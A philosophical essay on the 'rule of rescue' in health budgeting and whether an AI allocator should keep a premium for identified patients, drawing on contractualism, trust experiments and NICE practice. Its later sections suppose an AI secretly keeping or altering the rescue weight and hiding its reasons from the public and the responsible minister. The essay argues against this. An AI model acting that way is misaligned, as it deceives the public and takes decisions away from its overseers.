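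Hare argues that, after a vaccination campaign, there may be no fact about who would have died without it. In that case, the campaign did something fairly good for each of many people, by improving their odds, but nothing very good for any one of them. Hare thinks that, other things being equal, we should concentrate large benefits on one person instead of spreading smaller ones over several. However, he also accepts that two statistical people have a stronger claim than one identified person, so any rescue premium he allows must be below 2. Since the programme saves 2.5 people on average, the allocator could accept his argument and still fund it.

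### Whether the numbers return unnoticed

Rüger argues that ex ante contractualists add up small harms without admitting it. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the rest of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring those hostages and leaving each at 9.5 on a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health). A contractualist who can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box will save her, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much.

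If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in which, so each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage's expected level is (25/26) × 10 = 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is (1/26) × 10 + (25/26) × 9.5 = 9.52. Sacrificing the person in the ordinary box is then in everyone's interest, as far as anyone can tell, so Frick must accept it. This result depends on the number of heavy boxes. With 20, the options would be equally good for each hostage, and with fewer, each would prefer to spare the ordinary box. Yet the number of boxes doesn't affect how badly the villain hurts any one person.

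Frick describes this as counting the numbers without aggregating, which is partly right, since the numbers matter only by changing each person's own odds. But Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the results are much the same. When risks are spread evenly, the principle that is best for each person's prospects is roughly the one that is best for the total. Something similar happens in the £1 million example if nobody knows who the patient is. Suppose each of 10,001 people is equally likely to be the patient, and the hospital can treat her without finding out who she is. The treatment is then worth 20/10,001, or about 0.002 QALYs, to each person, while prevention is worth about 0.005. Everyone has a stronger complaint against choosing the treatment than against choosing prevention, so Frick would agree with the maximizer as long as the patient remained unidentified.

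That result is awkward for a defender who has just agreed that names do not matter. Frick replies that people cannot complain if we failed to identify them because the test exceeded a reasonable limit on what we should spend on information. If a test is cheap, we should run it. Żuradzki objects that a new test, or an official's reluctance to use one, could then change which policy is right. This worry becomes more pressing as prediction improves. Verweij finds the same arbitrariness in the timing of decisions. If a health service fixes its rescue budget in January, people who are already ill have strong ex ante claims, while those who fall ill in February had only weak ones when the service decided.

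### When many more people share the risk

Very large groups are the hardest cases for Frick. Suppose the £1 million could protect 10 million people instead of 10,000, with the same 1 in 4,000 reduction in risk for each. The programme would save 2,500 lives on average, but each member's complaint would still be worth only 0.005 QALYs, so the patient's complaint would still be the strongest. An allocator who scores QALYs would choose the rescue only if the rescue premium, w, were greater than the number of people protected divided by 4,000. That threshold is 2.5 for 10,000 people and 2,500 for 10 million, and it rises without limit as the group grows.

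Frick accepts that his view "goes too far" when the mine has 1,000 other workers and the rescue would lead to about 20 deaths. He thinks general well-being can then outweigh the trapped miner's claim. Rüger calls this ad hoc. If Frick can appeal to well-being whenever his theory has a bad implication, ex post contractualists can do so too, and it becomes unclear what contractualism contributes. This criticism is a little harsh because, as Steuwer points out, most people who believe in individual rights also think we may violate them to avoid a catastrophe, and they do not conclude that rights are worthless. But an allocator would still need to know how many deaths would override the patient's claim.

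Suikkanen tries to reach acceptable answers within contractualism. He judges complaints ex post, but lets people complain about the risks they lived under as well as the harms they suffered. He also lets the trapped miner complain that other people assured him they would help in an emergency and then left him to die. With 100 other miners, this extra complaint is enough to favour rescue. With a million, prevention would save 20,000 lives, and a principle that still favoured rescue would expose everyone to serious danger throughout their lives. A miner who died under that principle could complain about both his death and the danger, and Suikkanen thinks that together these complaints could outweigh the trapped miner's.

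Suikkanen's theory gives the answers that many people want in both cases, but partly because it is so flexible. He acknowledges that, whichever answers are plausible, some version of his view will match them if one adjusts how much complaints about risk count. This flexibility helps in defending contractualism, but much less in deciding what to do with £1 million. The complaint about broken assurances also depends on what people could expect. If a health service had always said that it would set w to 1, the patient could not claim that it had promised her more.

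Steuwer keeps the ex ante approach but changes whose prospects count. Suppose a government must either cause Bob Johnson to lose a leg or release dust that will kill exactly one Californian. Nobody knows who that person is, but his genes already make his death certain if the government releases the dust. Steuwer gives that person's complaint full weight and accepts the loss of Bob's leg. If a random process would instead choose the victim after the decision, nobody would yet be certain to die. Each Californian could complain only about a 1 in 40 million risk of death, so Steuwer would save the leg.

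On his view, the answer in the £1 million example depends on how the prevention programme works. If it screens for an inherited heart defect that will otherwise kill two or three people, those people are already doomed, so their complaints are as strong as the patient's. His view then favours prevention because it would save more people. If the programme puts up crash barriers, who would die without them is still a matter of chance, so the patient has the strongest complaint.

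This improves on Frick's view in one respect, since a patient with a diagnosis gets no priority over someone whose fatal condition nobody has found. But an allocator might have to choose screening over the patient and the patient over crash barriers, even if screening and barriers cost the same and saved equally many lives. To show that the difference matters, Steuwer uses a story about a Second World War air base where pilots had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. A plan to send half of them on one-way flights with heavier bombs would have doubled the average chance of survival, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the plan was repugnant because it would have doomed particular men. Nir Eyal suggested it was repugnant because their own commanders would have been killing them. Steuwer answers that it would be just as wrong to let the planes leave if saboteurs had emptied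 the fuel tanks.

### Solidarity and the end of a life

If individual claims do not justify rescue, a community may have its own reasons for it. In 2010, rescuers in Chile spent 69 days bringing up 33 miners from 700 metres underground, at a cost of $10 million to $20 million. Verweij thinks that a government that stopped such a rescue to pay for safer workplaces would deny something valuable. Neighbours and fellow citizens had treated the danger to the miners as a danger to all of them, and standing by the miners was part of what made them a community. He calls this constitutive solidarity and distinguishes it from the self-interest of miners who may need rescuing themselves one day.

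But he does not think it justifies expensive treatment for patients with rare diseases. A mining town can easily see a trapped miner's fate as its own, while a rare metabolic disease seldom means as much to a community. More importantly, people feel solidarity with those they regard as belonging, which can depend on popularity or a well-connected family. A health service has to treat people fairly whether or not their neighbours like them. This objection seems right, and it would apply equally to an AI dividing a public health budget.

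In *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, Sinclair offers two reasons that concern the patient herself. The first is that people who would otherwise die young have a special claim to more years. It might be better, for instance, to give five years to a 40-year-old than six to a 70-year-old. This cannot explain why we would also rescue elderly miners, so Sinclair adds a second reason, about how lives end. People value life stories that follow familiar patterns, often found in myths, and a sudden death can deprive someone of a fitting end. He therefore gives special weight to time to prepare for death. He criticises the National Health Service's extra allowance for patients with short life expectancy because it counts their remaining time from the treatment decision rather than from the diagnosis.

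Neither reason clearly favours the patient in the £1 million example. Sinclair thinks that people with a high underlying risk of early death count even if nobody has identified them, so anyone the programme would save from an inherited disease could have the same claim to more years. The patient also has a few weeks to say goodbye, whereas a man who dies of an undetected heart defect may have no warning. If the ending of a life story matters, that could be a reason to prevent his death first.

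### What this would mean for an AI

If people in danger have stronger claims, a welfare-maximizing AI has the wrong objective. Even if it predicted every death correctly and included every benefit of prevention, it could still wrong the patient by funding the programme. Its designers would have to include her claim in the objective as a separate moral reason and have the AI weigh it against the benefits to others. An AI that set w to 1 to remove a human bias would also remove that reason.

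The objective would still differ from human habits of rescue. On Frick's view, an unknown patient facing certain death has as strong a claim as one on the evening news, and publicity does not strengthen the claim of someone with a mild illness. To apply his view, an AI would need to know how much each person stands to lose, since a total loss of 50 QALYs could fall on three people or on 10,000. No fixed w would be enough, because the patient's claim takes priority over small individual benefits however many people receive them. An AI that followed this rule without exception would let 2,500 people die to save one patient. Someone would have to decide when the numbers are large enough to override her claim, which Frick leaves open.

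## The case that keeping the exception produces more welfare

A welfare maximizer who rejects every argument about individual claims may still have a reason to treat the patient. Comparing her 20 QALYs with the 50 from prevention leaves out other people's reactions to the choice, which also count toward total well-being. According to *The rule of rescue*, a utilitarian can justify a rescue if its total social utility outweighs what the best alternative use of the money would have achieved.

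Suppose the rescue has side effects worth R QALYs more than any side effects of prevention. The treatment then scores 20 + R and prevention scores 50, so the allocator should choose the treatment if R is greater than 30. An R of 30 makes the two options tie, as a w of 2.5 does, but R is a forecast, so anyone who defends the exception on this ground has to give it up if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

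### What reassurance would have to be worth

McKie and Richardson suggest that rescues strengthen people's belief that their community places great value on life. People who see the health service treat the patient may worry less about what would happen if they fell ill themselves. Spread over a million people, the 30 lost QALYs come to 0.00003 each, or about 16 minutes of healthy life. If the rescue improved everyone's quality of life by 1 per cent, the gain would make up for this loss in just over a day.

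A policy of rescuing loses much more health. A hundred such exceptions a year lose 3,000 QALYs, or about 26 hours of healthy life for each of the million people. The policy would break even only if the average resident felt 0.3 per cent better all year round, and many residents hardly think about the health service from one month to the next. A larger population would not make it easier to break even if it also had more patients to rescue.

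These figures show how much reassurance the exception needs to produce, but how much it does produce is a guess. *The rule of rescue* argues that measuring it would probably take two stages. Researchers would first find out what the treatment is worth to the patient, for example by asking people how many years of life they would give up to be in full health (the time trade-off). They would then find the extra social value of rescue with a person trade-off, which asks how many people receiving one treatment would be as good as a given number receiving another. But in the second stage, someone who says one rescue is worth 2.5 prevented deaths may feel reassured by rescues or may simply think that the patient has a stronger claim, and only the reassurance belongs in R.

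Reassurance probably also grows more slowly than the number of rescues. Suppose a hundred rescues a year gave each resident reassurance worth 30 hours of healthy life, but the first fifty alone gave 25. The whole policy would still be worth having, because each resident would lose only 26 hours to it. But the last fifty rescues would take 13 of those hours and add only 5, so a maximizer would stop at fifty, unless news that the fifty-first patient had been refused would undo the reassurance from the first fifty.

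A more awkward problem is that a rescue reassures only the people who hear about it, so a maximizer has a reason to save a child trapped in a well if a television crew is there and to leave the child if not. The working paper suggests that utilitarians can strengthen their case by separating demand for rescue that the media have manufactured from demand that arises without them. This is sensible, but it is not obvious why a utilitarian should care about the difference. An hour of comfort has the same value whatever its source, unless the comfort from satisfying manufactured demand fades sooner or encourages the media to manufacture more.

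### Money, obedience and trust

People who think that a health service would abandon them may vote to cut its budget or ignore its advice. If prevention buys a QALY for £20,000, an exception that loses 30 QALYs is equivalent to losing £600,000. With a budget of £1 billion, one such exception pays for itself if it prevents a cut of 0.06 per cent, while a hundred would have to prevent a cut of 6 per cent. The effect on whether people follow advice could matter as much. If a vaccine is worth 0.01 QALYs to each person who has it, an exception breaks even if 3,000 more people get vaccinated because of it.

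Those thresholds are arithmetic too, and the size of the real effects is unknown, but psychologists have measured whether people distrust someone who reasons like a maximizer. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports an experiment in which 219 Americans read two strangers' answers about whether to push the man off the footbridge. They then imagined handing each stranger up to 30 cents, which the experimenter would multiply and the stranger could return in any amount. On average, they would have handed over 63 per cent to the stranger who would not push and 40 per cent to the one who would. In a version with real money and 144 participants, the averages were 59 and 40 per cent.

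The gap was smaller, at 67 against 56 per cent, when a switch opened a trapdoor under the man and nobody had to push him. Participants who themselves approved of the sacrifice did not give significantly more to either stranger. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records one successful replication. But *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* varied five features of such dilemmas and found that the preference for deontologists does not always hold. One of those features, whether the harm comes from acting or from failing to act, matters here because an allocator that funds prevention fails to save the patient rather than killing her.

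An AI allocator is more like a public official than like a stranger in a game. Everett, Colombatto and more than thirty colleagues studied trust in officials in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021). They recruited 24,809 people in 22 countries in late 2020 and analysed the answers of those who had understood the tasks. Participants read about leaders who took sides in disputes over the pandemic. Some disputes concerned instrumental harm, which means sacrificing some people's interests for the greater good. Others concerned impartial beneficence, which means helping wherever help does the most good, even if that is in another country.

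Maximizing lowered trust in leaders when the dispute was about instrumental harm and raised it when the dispute was about impartial beneficence. On a seven-point scale, leaders who accepted instrumental harm scored 3.35 for trust, compared with 4.95 for those who rejected it. Leaders who favoured impartial beneficence scored 4.51, compared with 3.98 for those who put their own citizens first. Participants also voted on which leader should control a real donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. After a dispute about instrumental harm, 28 per cent chose the maximizing leader, compared with 60 per cent after one about impartial beneficence.

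It is hard to say which kind of dispute the £1 million example resembles. Funding prevention sends money where it does the most good without harming anyone to do so, which sounds like impartial beneficence. But people might see it as they saw the dispute over whether doctors short of ventilators should favour younger and healthier patients. The leader who opposed this said that "we cannot abandon our most vulnerable", and only about 15 per cent voted for the leader who supported it. An official who let the patient die to pay for prevention might also be accused of abandoning the vulnerable. However, all the ventilator patients were already ill, so the case does not show what people think about choosing between a patient and a prevention programme.

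### Trust in an artificial adviser

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of similar questions about AI, with 2,604 participants in Britain. Participants trusted the same advice less when they thought it came from an AI. They also tended to distrust advisers, human or artificial, who recommended killing one person as a means of saving others.

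One of their cases is fairly close to rescue spending. A man can give his charity savings either to a malaria prevention fund or towards a guide dog for a child with poor sight at his son's school. Across this case and one about volunteering, 67 per cent of participants preferred helping the person nearby and 22 per cent preferred the option that did more good. Participants placed more trust in advisers who agreed with the majority, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for whether each participant agreed with the advice. An allocator that funds prevention may therefore lose trust mainly because people disagree with that choice, rather than because they dislike maximizers in general. The comparison is imperfect because the child is not about to die and the man has a personal connection to him.

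In the last study, 377 people compared four advisers on whether a man should kill one colleague to stop a bomb from killing five others. In a second version of the dilemma, either a woman faced the choice or about 1,000 lives were at stake. Participants most trusted the adviser who always opposed the killing. They least trusted the one who changed its advice when a woman faced the choice but not when more lives were at stake. The adviser who always recommended the killing ranked in between, and almost half thought it was the most likely to be an AI. If people already expect an AI to maximize welfare, it may disappoint them less than a human official would when it turns down a rescue.

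Later work suggests that people can be influenced by advisers they trust less. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but still shifted their own judgments towards what the AI recommended. The shift was larger when the advice was not utilitarian. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which, when the stakes were high, people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one, especially if it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. A clear explanation might therefore earn some of the trust that a rescue premium would, with a much smaller loss of welfare.

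These experiments make it plausible that an allocator can lose trust by maximizing welfare. They don't provide an estimate of R, because none of them had participants choose between a rescue and a prevention programme, or measured whether participants later paid less tax or refused a vaccine.

### Habits of helping

Rescues may also keep people willing to help each other. People who have seen their council refuse to dig for a trapped child might be less likely to volunteer in the next emergency. At 20 QALYs a life, one exception makes up for the welfare it loses if it leads people to save 1.5 lives they otherwise would not have. For a hundred exceptions a year, people would have to save 150 more lives a year, which is a lot to expect from a health service's example.

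The nearest evidence is that the lesson about Rokia lowered the total that donors gave. But that lesson concerned people's own sympathy, whereas an AI that quietly moves a budget between programmes does not ask anyone to feel less. People could also respond to a refusal by helping more, such as by paying for the operation themselves.

### Insurance against the allocator's mistakes

A prevention programme may lower people's risk less than the allocator predicts, and nobody can identify the people it saved. It is usually easier to tell whether a patient survived a rescue attempt. A rescue premium could therefore protect the public from an allocator that relies too heavily on its own estimates.

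This argument requires the estimate to be too high on average, not just uncertain. If the programme is equally likely to produce 20 QALYs or 80, it still produces 50 on average, and the maximizer has already taken that uncertainty into account. But an allocator that picks the programme with the highest estimate is likely to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose it examines fifty programmes that would each really produce 20 QALYs, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 13. The best-looking programme will seem to produce about 49. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. It affects any allocator that picks the highest of many noisy estimates, even if it makes them honestly.

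In this case the patient's treatment would be as good as the programme that seemed to beat it by 29 QALYs. But a rescue premium is a crude remedy, because it would also favour the patient over a vaccine backed by decades of good evidence, and it would not correct a surgeon's optimism about a last-chance operation. A better allocator would lower each estimate in proportion to its unreliability, whether or not it was for a rescue. The case for a premium is stronger when the objective is wrong rather than the estimates. For example, RAND's planners gave no weight to the bomber crews' lives, and better forecasts would not have corrected that omission.

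### Why a maximizer might follow a rule

Most of these benefits come from a known practice of rescuing people and seldom from a single decision, so consequentialists who defend exceptions usually defend them as rules. The English philosopher R. M. Hare gave the standard account in *Moral Thinking* (1981). His two-level utilitarianism has an intuitive level, at which people follow fairly simple principles without calculating, and a critical level, at which they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. People need the intuitive level because they lack time and information and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the best.

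An official who accepted Hare's view might follow a rule to treat anyone with weeks to live as long as the treatment costs no more than £50,000 per QALY, without working out the value of reassurance for each patient. She would have chosen the rule because she expected it to do more good over the years than deciding each case afresh. If it stopped doing so, she would have no reason to keep it.

Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism, set out in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), gives rules a larger role than Hare's theory does. Hare thinks the right act is whatever does the most good, and that rules help people find it. Hooker thinks an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of each new generation came to accept it. An act can therefore be right because the best code requires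 it, even if breaking the code this once would do more good. If that code includes a rescue exception, treating the patient is right even though the allocator knows that prevention would produce more welfare.

Hooker also counts the burden of getting people to accept a code. Humans are already inclined to help someone in front of them, so teaching every generation not to do so could take a lot of effort and cause a lot of guilt. This supports a rescue exception in the rules people live by, but it is a much weaker reason to put one in an AI, because an AI would not feel guilty about following a different rule and its designers may be able to change its rule easily. Hooker's code also tells people to break its other rules when that is necessary to prevent a disaster, so a rescue exception would give way in those cases even if it belonged in the code.

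### Whether a more capable AI would outgrow the rule

Hare himself raised an objection to this argument. He imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge, unlimited speed of thought and no human weaknesses, and said it would not need intuitive principles because it could work out the best act every time. An AI is not an archangel, but as its forecasts improve, Hare's reasons for following simple principles become less persuasive. If it knows that this patient's treatment will produce only 5 QALYs of reassurance, paying for it anyway looks like what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship.

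One reply is that better forecasting removes only some kinds of error. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, draw on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can become more intelligent without acquiring better goals. An AI that counted QALYs perfectly but left out something people care about would pursue the wrong objective more effectively than a weaker AI would. A rule that limited its discretion could prevent a great deal of harm. This argument supports limiting the AI in some way, but a spending cap or a human veto might protect people better than a premium for rescue.

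Public expectations are a more specific reason to keep the exception. If a health service has always rescued trapped miners, people take mining jobs partly on that understanding, and a sudden refusal would disrupt plans as well as frighten people. Even an archangel would have to count that harm. But the harm depends on what people expect, and governments can change expectations by giving notice. If a service announced that it would set w to 1 in five years, much of the harm from disappointing people would disappear, although so would some of the reassurance.

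The most interesting reply concerns predictability, because it applies even if the AI never makes a mistake. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman points out that a consequentialist is hard to trust because he might decide to break the rule when dealing with you. An AI that rescued people only when the side effects were worth more than 30 QALYs would have this fault. People couldn't know in advance whether they would qualify, so its rescues would reassure them less, and fewer rescues would be worth carrying out. An AI that committed itself to rescuing everyone in a defined situation could therefore produce more welfare than one that calculated correctly each time.

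This is a good argument for having a rule, but w = 1 is also a rule. A service that never pays more than £20,000 per QALY is very predictable, and anyone can check whether it has kept to that limit. In the study with four advisers, people trusted consistent maximizing more than erratic refusals. To justify a rescue premium, its defender must also claim that a promise of rescue would comfort people more than a promise of efficiency, by enough to make up for the lost QALYs. That claim again depends on the unmeasured 26 hours, even before counting any losses from hospitals learning to present ordinary patients as emergencies.

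### Reasons an AI would not announce

Keeping an exception for its effects on the public raises a question about honesty. Suppose the health service says it treated the patient because every life is precious, but the AI actually chose the treatment because it would comfort a million other people. It did so even though about 1.5 more people would die on average than if it had funded prevention. If people learned this, they might no longer be comforted, and the AI would then have no reason to keep the exception.

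In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick concluded that a utilitarian may sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that utilitarians should keep this conclusion itself fairly quiet. Bernard Williams called this attitude "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it lets an enlightened few manage everyone else by standards they do not disclose. Hooker's theory rules it out because his code has to be one that nearly everyone accepts.

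In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick, arguing that if only consequences matter, and secrecy sometimes improves them, a consequentialist cannot object to secrecy in principle. Singer had already accepted a mild version of the idea. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he asked most people to give a modest share of their income because he thought this would raise more money than asking for the far larger share his own argument implies they should give. He explained this reasoning in the book, so he was not keeping it secret.

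De Lazari-Radek and Singer seem right about what consequentialism implies, but secrecy is especially risky for a public allocator. Such an allocator makes thousands of similar decisions, auditors can examine its records, and a single disclosure would cast doubt on all of them. Suppose a hundred secret exceptions a year produced 4,000 QALYs of comfort but lost 3,000, for a net gain of 1,000. If exposure would lose 20,000 QALYs by destroying trust, the expected loss would exceed the gain once the yearly chance of exposure passed 5 per cent. The AI would also have to keep the secret from the minister responsible for the budget, so it would be making a choice that belongs to her. This objection about authority is separate from whether the public trusts the system.

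Some reasons for an exception would still hold if the public understood them. People knowingly buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average, because they value not having to worry. A health service could tell residents that a hundred rescues a year cost £100 per resident and shorten each resident's healthy life by about 26 hours on average, and that in return it will not abandon anyone who is close to death. If residents still wanted that promise, the AI could keep the exception openly. If they felt safer only because they believed that the rescues also saved the most lives, the AI would have to keep misleading them to preserve the benefit.

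## The case that the public has authority over the exception

Even if the rescue exception is a mistake, justified neither by individual claims nor by any effect on public confidence, it could still be wrong for an AI to remove it. The £1 million belongs to taxpayers, who have asked a health service to spend it for them, and people may spend their own money unwisely. A financial adviser who thinks a client gives too much to the opera can tell her so, but he can't quietly redirect her donations to a malaria charity, even if he is right that the money would do more good there. On this view, an allocator that acts for other people needs their permission to change w, even if it has a good argument for w = 1.

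This argument supports following whatever policy the public has chosen, whether or not it includes a rescue exception. If the public had told its health service to set w to 1, an AI that treated the patient anyway because it found Frick persuasive would be overstepping in the same way.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes a similar point about AI in general. He thinks that because people disagree about morality, the main task is to find fair principles they can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. Otherwise some people will impose their views on others. An engineer who set w to 1 because she agreed with Singer would be imposing her view on everyone who agreed with Frick. NICE has similarly accepted that its own experts have no special legitimacy to impose their social values on the health service.

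Public authority over the exception doesn't mean that an AI should copy what people already do. Gabriel points out that people can be mistaken, so an AI can't become ethical just by learning from their existing choices. A long habit of paying for rescues doesn't show that people endorse it. To find out, somebody would have to ask them after they had thought about what rescues cost.

The way we ask the question could change the answer. Gabriel explores three methods for finding fair principles: looking for values that different moral traditions share, asking what people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be, and combining people's actual views, for example by voting. Someone who did not know whether she would be the patient would probably choose prevention, because it would improve her chances more. But she might vote to rescue the patient after seeing the patient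 on the news. Anyone who appeals to reflective endorsement therefore has to explain why one of these methods has more authority than another.

Engineering convenience could also decide the matter before anyone considers it. Gabriel expects that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, will fit moral theories that maximize something more easily than theories based on rights. An allocator might therefore end up with w = 1 because that was easiest to build.

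### What counts as permission

Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for decisions of this kind, called accountability for reasonableness. Shah, Cookson and colleagues (2011), in *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care*, list its four conditions. The allocator must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be relevant. People must be able to challenge a decision and get it revised. Some mechanism must ensure that the allocator meets the first three conditions.

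An AI that secretly changed w would fail this test, since the patient's family can't challenge a number they don't know about. Officials who made rescues out of unwritten habit would also fail. The test doesn't determine what w should be, since a health service could pass with w = 1 or w = 3 if it published the figure, defended it and heard appeals.

NICE says that it follows this approach, but Charlton argues that it falls short for very rare diseases. By 2021, NICE had approved all 13 drugs it had assessed under its special programme for these diseases. At the programme's higher limits, for each QALY these patients gain, other patients probably lose between 6 and 60. NICE mentions the vulnerability of small patient groups and the difficulty of recovering research costs, but has not fully explained why these justify such a large exception for very rare diseases and none for slightly more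 common ones. NICE still states in *Our principles* that it "cannot apply the 'rule of rescue'".

An AI working for NICE would therefore find that NICE's decisions seem to follow a different policy from its principles. The AI would have no authority to choose the one it preferred, so the sensible course would be to point out the conflict and ask which to follow. The law does not settle the matter either, because Parliament requires NICE to have regard to the broad balance between benefits and costs, which is less than requiring it to maximize health.

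### What Oregon and England chose

Around 1990, Oregon tried to rank medical treatments in public. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A commission ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness, which produced the list that put surgery for appendicitis below dental caps. Charlton notes that the state had to reorder the list substantially because policy-makers and the public wanted potentially life-saving treatments to come first. The commission sorted its 1991 list of 709 pairs mainly by type of benefit, then adjusted it by hand. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery were near the top. The legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 pairs.

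People in Oregon could partly see the opportunity cost, because moving one treatment up the list pushed others towards the line below which the state would pay for nothing. But the list did not show how much health each move would lose, and cost had little influence on the revised order. About 1,000 people had attended the commission's 47 public meetings, but most worked in health care and few were on Medicaid. Oregon is good evidence that people will reject a ranking based purely on cost-effectiveness, but weak evidence that the people who stood to lose treatment had agreed to a particular alternative.

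In England, NICE asked its question more directly. It used to consult a Citizens Council, whose members were broadly representative of the adult population. NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006) reports a three-day meeting at which 27 members considered whether NICE should take the rule into account. Six opposed any exceptional treatment, arguing that the health service has duties to groups as well as to individuals. The other 21 thought NICE should apply the rule in certain exceptional cases, within limits.

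The members found the phrase "rule of rescue" unhelpful and replaced it with "exceptional case". They suggested that NICE ask whether a treatment would prevent immediate loss of life, whether its cost was prohibitive, and whether people would think less of their society if NICE refused it. They also wanted NICE to consider whether approval would encourage other patient groups to lobby for poor-value treatments. None of their criteria concerned whether the patient was identifiable. The majority therefore seems to have endorsed some priority for severity and imminence, which is harder to reject using the debunking argument, but not for identifiability.

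The members knew that rescues compete with other uses of money, because NICE's question mentioned improving the lives of people who were not in immediate danger and saving many future lives through prevention, such as treating high blood pressure. But the question gave no figures, so a member could vote for an exception without deciding whether one rescue was worth 1.5 additional deaths. The 21 votes support having some exception, but not a w of 2.5 or any other specific number.

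The Council discussed money more directly in November 2008, when NICE asked when it should recommend treatments that cost more per QALY than its usual limit. NICE's *Departing from the threshold* reports that only 2 of 29 members would never go above the limit. This is better evidence of endorsement because the question was about paying more for the same benefit. The members still disagreed about which factors should count and how much, and acknowledged that they had made such choices "only in our imaginations".

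NICE had by then declined to adopt a rule of rescue. In guidance that Shah and colleagues quote, it said it had to consider present and future patients who are anonymous and may have nobody to argue for them. The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much* described this as overruling the Citizens Council. A NICE director told the newspaper that NICE's general guidance already allowed for exceptional cases, so it needed no separate rule. Tony Calland, chair of the British Medical Association's ethics committee, disagreed. He thought that wasting a little money hardly mattered if doctors were doing their best for humanity. But, as NICE had pointed out, that money would have paid for someone else's treatment.

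In January 2009, NICE introduced a different exception, allowing its committees to give extra weight to treatments for patients who would normally live less than 24 months, if the treatment normally added at least three months of life and was for a small group of patients. For sunitinib, a kidney cancer drug, a QALY had to count 70 per cent more than usual (a w of 1.7) to bring the cost per QALY down to £30,000. NICE regarded this as separate from the rule of rescue, and it was right to, because the extra weight went to any eligible patient, whether or not anyone knew their name.

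This policy is much closer to an authorized exception than a habit of rescue is. NICE published its criteria, consulted on them for five weeks and dropped one in response. An AI could apply such a policy without guessing what the public wanted.

### People who cannot argue their case

Consultation works best for people who know they have something to lose. Charlton points out that NICE hears from patients and their carers but doesn't know which other treatments its recommendations will displace, so nobody can identify the people who will lose those treatments. The Independent reported that Kate Spall won her mother access to a kidney cancer drug and then campaigned for other patients. No one could run a similar campaign for the two or three people the prevention programme would save, because nobody, including those people, knows who they are.

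The other members of the prevention group have little reason to get involved. Each of the 10,000 stands to gain a little under two days of healthy life on average, which is too little to justify writing to a politician. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

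This is a serious objection to letting lobbying set w. It is less serious if the public votes, because the 10,000 outnumber the patient. It is also less serious if a panel like the Citizens Council decides, because its members are there to represent the population rather than the patients in the room. A health service could also appoint someone to speak at every hearing for the people who would lose, and an AI could estimate how many people each decision would leave without care and what care they would miss. NICE says it already counts people "who are not known and not represented", but including them in a calculation does not give them an advocate. Some of the people who would lose have not yet been born, so no procedure can ask for their consent.

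### When the public chooses badly

Even an informed majority might vote for an unfair premium, such as one that goes only to children on television, or one that favours children of its own nationality, as the American participants did when they offered less to Russian children. Publicity and nationality would still not be fair reasons for letting someone else die.

Defenders of public authority can accept this, because few of them think that authority is unlimited. NICE has to obey equality law whatever its Citizens Council recommends. Defenders need to show that a rescue exception is a mistake the public is entitled to make, rather than a wrong it has no authority to commit. Giving extra weight to patients because their cases are on television looks like a wrong. Giving it to every patient within weeks of death is harder to rule out as unfair, since it treats patients in the same position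 alike.

A critic could reply that any such premium leads to more deaths, which nobody can authorize on behalf of the people who die. But most public spending has this effect. A town that spends £1 million on a museum gives up the 50 QALYs the prevention programme would have produced, while a town that spends it on the patient gives up 30. Anyone who denies on this ground that the public has authority to fund the rescue would have to deny that it has authority to fund the museum, which would leave the public very little to decide.

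Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, question whether AI should follow what people want at all. They argue that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target because these preferences often lead societies into dysfunction and evolved under conditions quite unlike ours. They would hold AI to a minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference could override. Fair procedures do little to reassure them, since people whose values fall below that standard might use the procedures to endorse those values.

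Kazeev and Phan's argument mostly doesn't support correcting the exception, because they leave a wide range of legitimate trade-offs between values to people. For example, someone has to decide whether to judge advice about education by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they don't want the minimum standard to settle that. How much a QALY from a rescue should count seems to be a similar choice. An AI that met their standard would have to be accurate about the 30 lost QALYs, but could then apply whatever w it had been given.

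Their proposal also counts against hiding a correction. They treat honesty as a constraint, so an AI may not deceive people even when doing so would produce a better outcome. The constraint also rules out misleading omissions. An AI that reported a ranking without revealing that it had replaced the public's w with its own would break it.

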